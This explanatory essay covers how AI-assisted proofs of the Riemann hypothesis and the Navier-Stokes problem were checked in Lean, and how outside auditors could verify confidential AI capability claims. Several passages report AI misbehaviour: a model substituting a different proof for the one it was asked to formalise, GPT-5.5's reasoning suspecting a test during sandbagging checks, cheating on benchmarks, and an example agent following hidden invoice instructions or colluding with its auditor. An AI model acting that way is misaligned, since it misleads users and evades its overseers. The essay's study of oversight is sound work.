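Dozens of identical builds don't show that the code is harmless, because malicious code would do the same thing on every machine. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in a Lean project can spoil the verification or destroy files. The community therefore ran its main checks on the export, which the checkers read as data without running the author's programs.

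Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, has had bugs, and a strange enough proof might exploit one. Programmers have written other kernels in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

| Check | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, one module at a time | Rubinstein | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
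| nanoda, an independent kernel | Rubinstein and Sutherland | Accepted in both runs; about 28 minutes in Sutherland's |
| con-leche, another independent checker | Sutherland | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, another independent checker | Sutherland | Accepted all modules, five of them only after he raised a limit on computing steps |
| Lean's kernel, on the complete export | Sutherland | Still running |

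Separate kernels would not help if the logic they all implement were faulty. The joint statement addresses this with con-leche and a related checker, con-ron. Each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Enter.co credits nanoda with the same guarantee, but the joint statement does not.

The last row of the table differs slightly from the joint statement, which on 21 November listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's log showed that check still running a day later. Someone else may have finished it first, or the statement may have listed it slightly too early. The discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had accepted every module separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export.

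Before the checks finished, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had put his confidence at 98 or 99%, about the same as the Kepler referees' when they stopped after four years. Afterwards, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero". Something could still be wrong, for example if experts misread a one-line definition or several independent programs failed on the same proof, but this is very unlikely.

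### A joke and a shorter proof

Alpöge had said a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. News outlets repeated the figure, but on 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him on his own code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." The joke did not affect the checks, because the case for the theorem rested on the code. If it had rested on his word, the joke would have been a good reason to doubt the theorem.

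On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter proofs of the same five theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, while the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein checked the shorter one in a day. Its 794 modules compiled, the five statements were identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted it, including Lean's own. His computers couldn't run the comparison tool in its protective sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

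The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't decided what to do about the Claude-assisted proof. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The delay isn't evidence against the proof, because the rules require publication and acceptance, which Lean doesn't check.

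### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Alpöge published code without a paper, while OpenAI published both for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem about these equations asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up" after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can blow up.

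The Lean proof has hundreds of thousands of lines. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, De Moura says that community members checked it with programs they built themselves, and that it passed. The magazine adds that mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question. Enter.co describes OpenAI's result as solving part of the problem. Lean can't settle that debate, because it is about how the theorem relates to a problem stated in ordinary language.

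An outsider also needs to compare the paper with the code. OpenAI's repository describes the code as a formalisation of the results in its paper, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean has not verified OpenAI's paper. They distinguish between finding any proof that Lean accepts for a given theorem and translating a whole text into Lean, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments, without changing what they mean. Finding a proof that Lean accepts shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written argument for it is correct.

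They demonstrate this with a small theorem about the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of this, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, as one can see by setting x = 0, where p is 1 but the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). It proves the theorem immediately, because a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1.

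The researchers asked the model to write the incorrect argument as a Lean proof that would compile. The model instead used the right factors and returned a valid proof of the theorem. Lean correctly accepted this proof, but a user who took that as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled. In a second example, the written proof was correct, and the model replaced it with a different correct proof.

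An AI system often writes a Lean proof by drafting it, reading the errors and revising until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't test whether the final version follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, Lean will accept only a proof that departs from it.

#### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work. One concerns Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result about functions on a torus, which one can picture as a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operator N measures how quickly a function F changes in a fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the derivatives can become when one reverses N, written N⁻¹. If ‖F‖ᵣ stands for the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order r, the two versions are:

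- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are numbers that depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses four extra derivatives of F and the Lean code uses five.

The four extra derivatives come from treating F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Reversing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|^m. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F ensures that its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Multiplying these three factors gives |k|^−3. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the terms shrink faster than |k|^−2, as these do. The Lean proof takes a slightly different route and sums terms that shrink like |k|^−4, which requires one more derivative.

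The Lean version is weaker than the paper's because it requires control of more derivatives of F. Proving it doesn't prove the paper's version, so Lean has not verified Lemma 8.6 as the paper states it. This doesn't suggest that the lemma is false, since the paper's sum is also finite. The extra derivative doesn't affect the main theorem, because Lean accepted a complete proof that uses the weaker bound.

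A second, larger mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure. The corresponding Lean theorem has a different bound, which depends on an additional quantity and is proved by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help find these differences, and told it they were concerned about a mistranslation. A leading prompt like that might encourage a model to invent problems, but the researchers checked both cases by hand, and anyone can look up the five derivatives in the public code. They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, even though Lean has verified the theorem.

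The paper also proves that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. The result doesn't prevent a careful reader from comparing one paper with one Lean library.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what a mathematician wants from the proof. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can check the statement and then rely on the Lean code. But someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, with four derivatives, has to read the paper's proof of it.

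### From the theorem to the capability claim

The Lean checks support the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true about as strongly as anyone could ask. The claim that Claude can prove it is about a system, so a checker also needs to know which model was used, what people contributed, how many attempts failed and what the work cost.

The supposedly unsolved Erdős problems turned out to have published solutions. That is very unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, because thousands of mathematicians would have noticed a published proof. The theorem is new, but we can't tell from that who had the ideas behind the proof.

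The main evidence about Claude's role is Alpöge's note. According to Head Topics, he said serious work began on 6 October and described trying several approaches. On 15 November a combination of existing methods produced the breakthrough, and the proof for Dirichlet L-functions followed the next day. He said that he had set the direction but that Claude had proposed important ideas for combining the methods, some of which lay outside his field and which he didn't fully understand. Mint (2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

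Alpöge's account is testimony from someone with an interest in the answer. He works for the company that sells Claude, and he made the announcement a day after its shares began trading. But mathematicians normally gain by claiming credit for a proof, and he gave up much of that credit and admitted that he hadn't mastered the argument. His account is believable, but a checker can't verify it from four pages.

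Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, read the same note and emphasised the human contribution. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he says it seemed clear that Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". A specialist who knows which ideas are promising may save a model months of fruitless searching. The proof could be correct however many such hints Alpöge supplied.

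Without the full transcripts, the claim that Claude found the decisive idea is undecidable for outsiders, even though the theorem is not in doubt.

The announcement also didn't specify which version of Claude Alpöge had used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The outlet later reported that it was an internal version, so a customer can't assume that the public product would do as well. menow.fr adds that the published documents contain no procedure a subscriber could follow to reproduce the work.

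Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes an Anthropic prototype that generates cryptographic evidence that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Checking the evidence takes about 17 seconds for a reply of about a thousand tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Producing it takes roughly 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, which would be expensive for six weeks of research. The evidence would show which model wrote the reply, but not whether the important idea was already in the prompt.

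FlashProve has a problem similar to the Navier–Stokes mismatch. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three agree, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

The cost of the OpenAI result also affects what it shows. According to Enter.co, the result reportedly took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems working in parallel on a non-public version of OpenAI's tools. If those figures are right, the result is evidence of what a very large and expensive search can achieve, and weaker evidence of what one model would do for an ordinary user.

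#### Was the problem chosen in advance?

A single solved problem, like a filmed demonstration, may be the best of many attempts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, argues that this objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. He says that people had singled it out for decades as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. He also notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

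The argument has some force. There are only seven Millennium problems, so a developer that tried them all would have had far fewer chances to get lucky than one that tried every open problem in mathematics. But Anthropic hadn't registered the attempt beforehand, and nobody outside the company knows what else its staff tried. The choice of problem doesn't show how much of the work Alpöge did. Yudkowsky also predicts that the same methods will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. That may be right, but it is a much broader claim than the proof can support.

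#### Credit and understanding

Lean has also changed how mathematicians establish who proved something first. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that researchers were using Lean to time-stamp their Navier–Stokes results, claiming a theorem before writing an explanation that people could follow. It noted that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had held back one result because Lean hadn't yet verified it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

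A dated Lean file works like the hash commitments described earlier, with the advantage that the theorem in it is true. But the file can't show where the main idea came from. As with Claude's enzymes, the model might have learned the idea from someone's unpublished draft.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had been working on for almost 12 years. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, told reporters that Masullo had avoided AI partly because a model might produce a proof without giving due credit. Conrad also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand.

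Other mathematicians accept the proof but share part of that complaint. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet, and Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it had come from AI. Enter.co reports that a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics objected to presenting such work as progress in mathematics, and that other researchers dismissed this as professional protectionism. The objection is about the purpose of mathematics, so running a proof checker again won't resolve it.

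Rubinstein has started writing an explanation, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. His 265-page draft of 22 November covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code contains a complete proof, but nobody has yet turned all of it into an argument that a mathematician could follow on paper.

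That work also matters for credit, because mathematicians can't look for the main ideas in earlier papers or ask who first had them until they know what those ideas are. Rubinstein's draft already lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

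## Outside audits when the records are confidential

Anyone with a suitable computer can check a Lean proof, but many claims about AI systems rest on records that a company won't publish. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the figure. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents.

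An auditor testing the 26% would have to start with the definitions, because the line between "large parts of a task" (AL3) and "most of a task" (AL4) is a matter of judgement. Anthropic places more than 90% of the work at AL3 or AL4, which leaves at least 64% at AL3. A human rater who moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4 would raise Claude's share to about 32%, and one who moved a quarter of the AL4 work down to AL3 would lower it to about 20%.

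Claude's share of the work also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. Suppose Claude led 26 tasks that took an hour each, and people led 74 tasks that took ten hours each. Claude would have led 26% of the tasks, but those tasks would account for only about 3% of the hours.

With access to the records, the auditor could draw 400 pieces of work at random, have people rate them without seeing the models' ratings, and ask the staff involved what Claude had done. That sample would give a margin of error of about 4 points. Anthropic couldn't let the public do this without exposing its research plans and employees' messages.

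Several other kinds of claim have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Mint reports that an automatic monitor on Anthropic's internal platform blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August. Outsiders can't check figures like these, and they usually can't check claims about unreleased models, the contents of training data, or the number of attempts a developer discarded, so they need someone with access to check on their behalf.

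Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. How far the public should believe these evaluators depends on what the evaluators can see, how long they have, and how much they must accept without checking.

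### Four levels of assurance

In a 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. They wrote the levels for safety and security audits, but an auditor would need much the same access to test a capability claim. In the table, black-box access means the auditor can send the model prompts and read its replies. White-box access means the auditor can also examine the model's parameters and internal workings, and grey-box access is between the two.

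| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, including its written reasoning; a little internal information about that system | Can find obvious problems, but relies heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Can find carelessness and cherry-picked results, but assumes that the samples are representative and the company isn't trying to deceive |
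| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Can find most concealment, but could miss very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

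In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices". They recommended it as a minimum for the most capable AI systems in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the methods. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

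Suppose a developer claims that its model solves 60% of 200 secret programming tasks. An AAL-1 auditor could test the model on the auditor's own private tasks to see whether the score was plausible, but couldn't tell whether the developer had run the original test ten times and published the best result. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests and read some of the logs, and might find the other nine runs if those logs included them.

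Even an AAL-3 auditor could miss those runs. At that level, auditors look for hidden activity by accounting for the company's computing power, and the paper's sample conclusion rules out only undisclosed runs "exceeding the agreed threshold". Companies and auditors would presumably set that threshold with the training of large models in mind. Ten attempts at 200 tasks use very little computing power by comparison. Having someone outside the company count the attempts may be a cheaper and more effective way to check a claim about a test score.

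An accurate audit can also mislead people if it examined something other than what they care about. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company usually has many versions of a model, with different tools, filters and instructions. If an auditor confirms M's 60% on an internal version with extra tools, customers may get a weaker one. From AAL-2 upwards, the auditor checks that the model it tested is the one the company provides.

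Anthropic's planned evaluators would have far more access than AAL-1 requires, but access alone doesn't determine the level. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

### What developers recommend

Two of the most detailed guides to outside evaluation come from developers. OpenAI based *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) on its experience with outside testers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes practices among its member companies. Both guides contain useful advice, but evaluators would be examining the same companies that wrote them.

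OpenAI advises evaluators to decide which of three claims they are testing, because each needs a different setup:

- To find out what a system can do, give it the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare systems, keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness for all of them or a fixed set chosen beforehand.
- To test safeguards, mount the strongest credible attack that the expected attacker could afford.

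A model's score can depend heavily on its token budget. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. Evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound on the system's ability, because a larger budget might well have produced a higher one.

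OpenAI also wants reports to explain how the evaluators looked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, answers the model had already seen, and sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). After people reviewed GPT-5.4's successes and discounted those that involved cheating, for instance, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

Some of these checks depend on confidential records. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered correctly, so its behaviour gave little sign that it was deliberately underperforming. But Apollo also read the model's private reasoning, and in 52% of those samples it found moderate or strong signs that the model suspected a test, compared with none in a control condition. An outsider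 who saw only the answers would have found the result more reassuring than Apollo did. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had access to such reasoning in its evaluations since GPT-5.

One recommendation also favours OpenAI's own software. The company asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its harness for programming agents, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing coding systems. Codex is a sensible place to test OpenAI's models, since customers use them there, but a less obvious choice for comparisons because a competitor's model may work better in a harness designed for it.

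The Frontier Model Forum focuses more on what outsiders are there to do. They may confirm a developer's tests by rerunning them or reviewing their design and reasoning, test the same claim by their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. Readers need to know which of these happened, because a biologist who helped a company design its tests has probably improved them but hasn't independently checked the results. The forum notes that assessors seldom rerun everything, and concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety, or close to a threshold. That saves money but leaves the unsurprising results unchecked, including any wrong ones that match what the developer expected.

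The forum disagrees with Brundage and colleagues most about access. It would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while they want auditors to have deep access and, at the higher levels, to follow up any concern. The forum's caution is reasonable, because a leak of a model's parameters could be very damaging. But if the developer decides what is necessary, the auditor may never learn of a record it should have asked for.

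Brundage and colleagues argue that other industries have found ways to let outsiders examine confidential records. When one company considers buying another, it may send a separate team to examine sensitive documents in an isolated room or computer system. AI auditors could similarly work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops, and divide the work so that no single person sees everything. A company that fears leaks can therefore restrict what information leaves its control without withholding records from the audit team.

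OpenAI's guide doesn't discuss who should pay the evaluators or whether a developer may edit their reports. The forum leaves funding and the sharing of findings for later work, and its report excludes AI auditing and general performance tests. An evaluator could follow both documents closely and still depend on the developer for income and permission to publish.

### Grading independence

Auditors usually describe themselves as independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) think this distinction is too crude for AI agents, partly because auditors increasingly use AI systems themselves. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, they grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three things: the principal (P), meaning whoever controls the auditor; the substrate (S), meaning the models, tools and computers on which a system depends; and the evidence (E).

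| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what the auditor's system shares with the audited one | E: what the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model family, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | Logs that the provider controls |
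| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with checkpoints held by an outside witness |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | No component that learned from data, and a separate route to the records | Records made inside secure hardware, or with a cryptographic proof of what the model computed |

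The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(P, S, E)

Suppose M's developer pays an outside firm to check M's 60% score. The firm is a separate organisation, so P is 2. It recalculates the score with a short program that anyone can run, and it shares no AI components with M, so S is 3. But it works from unsigned logs that the provider controls, so E is 1. The grade is the lowest of the three values, which is 1.

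If a regulator appointed and paid the firm instead, P would rise to 3, but the grade would stay at 1 because the developer could have altered the logs before anyone saw them. If the developer signed its logs and regularly sent checkpoints to an outside witness, the original firm's grade would be min(2, 3, 2), or 2.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the minimum score because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can suppress its findings, and an honest auditor can be fooled by false records. If the scores were averaged, a high score for independence could offset a low score for evidence.

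They illustrate the effect with an invented agent that checks invoices. It can fail in four ways: a supplier's note contains hidden instructions, someone resubmits an invoice with new payment details, an operator rewrites the log afterwards, or the agent colludes with the auditor's agent. Under their assumptions, a regulator-appointed auditor with good tools but only the provider's logs (3, 3, 1) would catch 85.9% of the hidden instructions and 100% of the resubmitted invoices that the agent had missed. It would catch none of the rewritten logs or the collusion, because the provider's logs would contain no reliable trace of either. The paid firm would catch and report about 77% of the hidden instructions and 90% of the resubmitted invoices by the same formula, which assumes that a firm in its position reports only nine in ten of the faults it finds.

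These percentages come from assumptions about how often auditors fail and report failures, so they don't predict how a real audit would go. The zeros depend only on the assumption that rewriting and collusion leave no usable trace in such logs.

#### Models that rate their own work

Anthropic's 26% figure has the opposite problem from the paid firm's audit. The company's own models rated work by Claude, so under this rubric S is 0 and so is the overall grade. The figure could still be right, but a mistake in how Claude describes or understands its work might go unnoticed because the rater could make the same mistake. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite evidence that AI judges tend to prefer text they would have written themselves.

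Using more raters helps less than one might expect. If n raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the raters always fail together, the panel is worth this many independent raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters is 0.5, ten raters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. People who rated a random sample of Anthropic's records would share none of Claude's components, though they might still find the same cases difficult.

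#### What the grade leaves out

Audits with the same overall grade can differ widely. In the invoice model, audits with a grade of 1 catch anywhere from none to 51.6% of the failures they are worst at catching, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three numbers. A 2 for evidence also may not be worth as much as a 2 for control. When the researchers compared ways of combining the grades, multiplying them predicted the model's results slightly better than taking the minimum. They kept the minimum partly because it shows readers which grade is lowest.

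A high grade also doesn't show that the records are complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which the software stopped reading after 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses, it returned exactly that amount, so it may have missed the rest of the content. Signatures, checkpoints and secure hardware wouldn't reveal such a gap. Each record should therefore state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what the observer left out and why. A second writer, such as the mail gateway in Zhao's example, can then help show whether that statement is true.

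### What an auditor should publish

When the records are confidential, the public sees only the auditor's statement. If the statement says just that a respected firm "verified" the claim, readers can't tell whether the firm spent a year in the company's offices or an afternoon reading a slide deck. A useful statement answers six questions:

- Scope: which claim, model version and dates did the audit cover?
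- Access: what did the auditor see, and what did the developer refuse to show?
- Methods: what did the auditor test, and how did it look for errors and cheating?
- Payment: who paid, and does the auditor have other business with the developer?
- Editing: could the developer change the text, delay it or stop its publication?
- Disagreements: where did the auditor and the developer reach different conclusions?

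METR has published several examples that show why these answers matter. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research and development, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought this was weak evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's size and wording, its coarse questions, and the difficulty people have in estimating such things accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

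A public disagreement like this is valuable because it lets readers judge the dispute. If METR had published only a list of the documents it reviewed, readers might have taken the review as an endorsement.

METR limits the conclusions of its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The updated review takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. A separate version assesses the risk report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and an appendix explains how the two reviews differ, so readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. Readers still need to check that Anthropic made the expected changes.

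Editing rights are more complicated when evidence is confidential. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which confidential evidence appeared in the public report, but they "had no editorial control".

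This is probably the best that an auditor can do without publishing secrets, but it still gives the companies some influence. Suppose an auditor relies on ten confidential documents, six favourable to a company and four unfavourable, and the company lets it disclose only the favourable ones. Readers would see a one-sided selection even if the auditor wrote the report freely. To correct this, the auditor can say how many documents the company withheld from publication and whether they would change the conclusion.

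Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies. These measures help readers decide how much to rely on an audit, though they don't show whether it is biased or sound. METR mentions in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

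An auditor who made a statement about Anthropic's 26% would have to be just as precise about what they had confirmed. Globaia gives a second-hand account of METR's inquiry inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, which used internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. By this account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

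A checker should look for METR's own statement before relying on those numbers. Even if they are right, they don't confirm the 26%, because they are about how fast the models improve, not who does the work. Suppose 26% of the company's working time went into tasks that Claude now finishes instantly, and nothing else changed. The work would take 74% as long, so the company would be only about 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would require AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead. It could also happen if Claude led almost nothing but made everyone's own work twice as fast.

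### Testing a model without seeing it

A developer with a secret model fears theft if it hands the model over, and an auditor with secret test questions fears that the developer will train its next model on them. Secure hardware can let them run the test without either side seeing the other's material.

Some processors can create an enclave, an isolated area whose memory even the computer's owner can't normally read. A test inside one might go as follows:

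1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions and grade the answers. They publish the program's hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave, calculates its hash and signs a report of it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. This is called attestation.
3. Both sides check that the report matches the published hash. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
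4. The enclave runs the test and deletes the material. It releases the score, with hashes of the model and the questions, under a signature that only the attested program could have made.

An outsider can check the signature and the hashes without seeing the model or the questions. Once the test is no longer in use, the auditor can publish the questions, and outsiders can check that they match the hash.

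Schnabl and colleagues proposed this kind of test in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software from the nonprofit OpenMined for running evaluations in secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips. The pilot used only small models that weren't in commercial service, so it shows that the method works but not that a company could easily use it for its largest models.

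Anyone relying on the signature must still trust that the manufacturer has kept its keys safe and that the enclave does not leak secrets through side channels, such as tiny differences in timing or power use. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that attestation shows which code ran, but not that the code behaved correctly. If the agreed grader passes empty files, the enclave will still sign the inflated score.

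Attestation doesn't reveal unreported runs either, so someone outside the company would still have to count them. A hash of the tested model helps customers only if they can tell that the service they pay for uses that model. To show this, the developer would have to serve the model from attested hardware too, or let an auditor compare the served model with the tested one.

#### Proofs instead of trusted chips

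A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's parameters, runs the model, and produces a proof that the committed parameters gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without learning the parameters.

In many of these methods, the developer encodes the whole calculation as a polynomial that has a required form only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a billion and the checker picks a point at random from 10^38 possibilities, a false calculation has at most one chance in 10^29 of passing. The checker can therefore catch a single wrong step without repeating the billions of others. Random numbers mixed into the encoding hide the parameters.

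*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to benchmark scores. The method keeps the model's parameters private but uses public test inputs. To keep the inputs secret too, an auditor would have to commit to them separately, and the proof would have to cover that commitment.

The main drawback is cost. If FlashProve's ratio of roughly 72 to 1 held for a whole test, a test that normally costs $1,000 in computing would cost about $72,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider such proofs not yet ready for routine use with the largest models.

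Neither an enclave nor a proof can show whether the test was good or how many other runs the developer didn't disclose. For most claims, an enclave is probably more practical for now. A proof may be worth the extra computation when the two sides don't trust any chip manufacturer, or when a few answers matter a great deal.

### What audit rules require

Laws and standards already call for outside checks in some areas, but they tend to focus more on who the auditor is than on the evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the law's definition of an independent auditor concerns only who controls the auditor. An auditor could meet that definition while using the same model as the hiring tool or relying on logs that the tool's maker could have changed.

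The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements. Depending on the system, either the provider or an officially designated outside body carries out the assessment. The Act also requires automatic logs, but doesn't require them to be kept in a way that reveals tampering. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are already regulated.

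A British government toolkit published in September 2026 helps public bodies manage the risks of their AI systems. It includes testing by people "independent from the AI project team", but the process is mainly self-assessment. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that certify how companies manage AI, has rules on impartiality, but Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it doesn't address shared models or the integrity of the evidence.

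These rules deal with particular uses, public bodies or management systems. None would require Anthropic to let an outsider check what share of its research Claude leads. Anthropic's plan to admit evaluators goes further than the rules require, but it is voluntary, so the public will need to know what access the evaluators received and whether the company can withdraw it.
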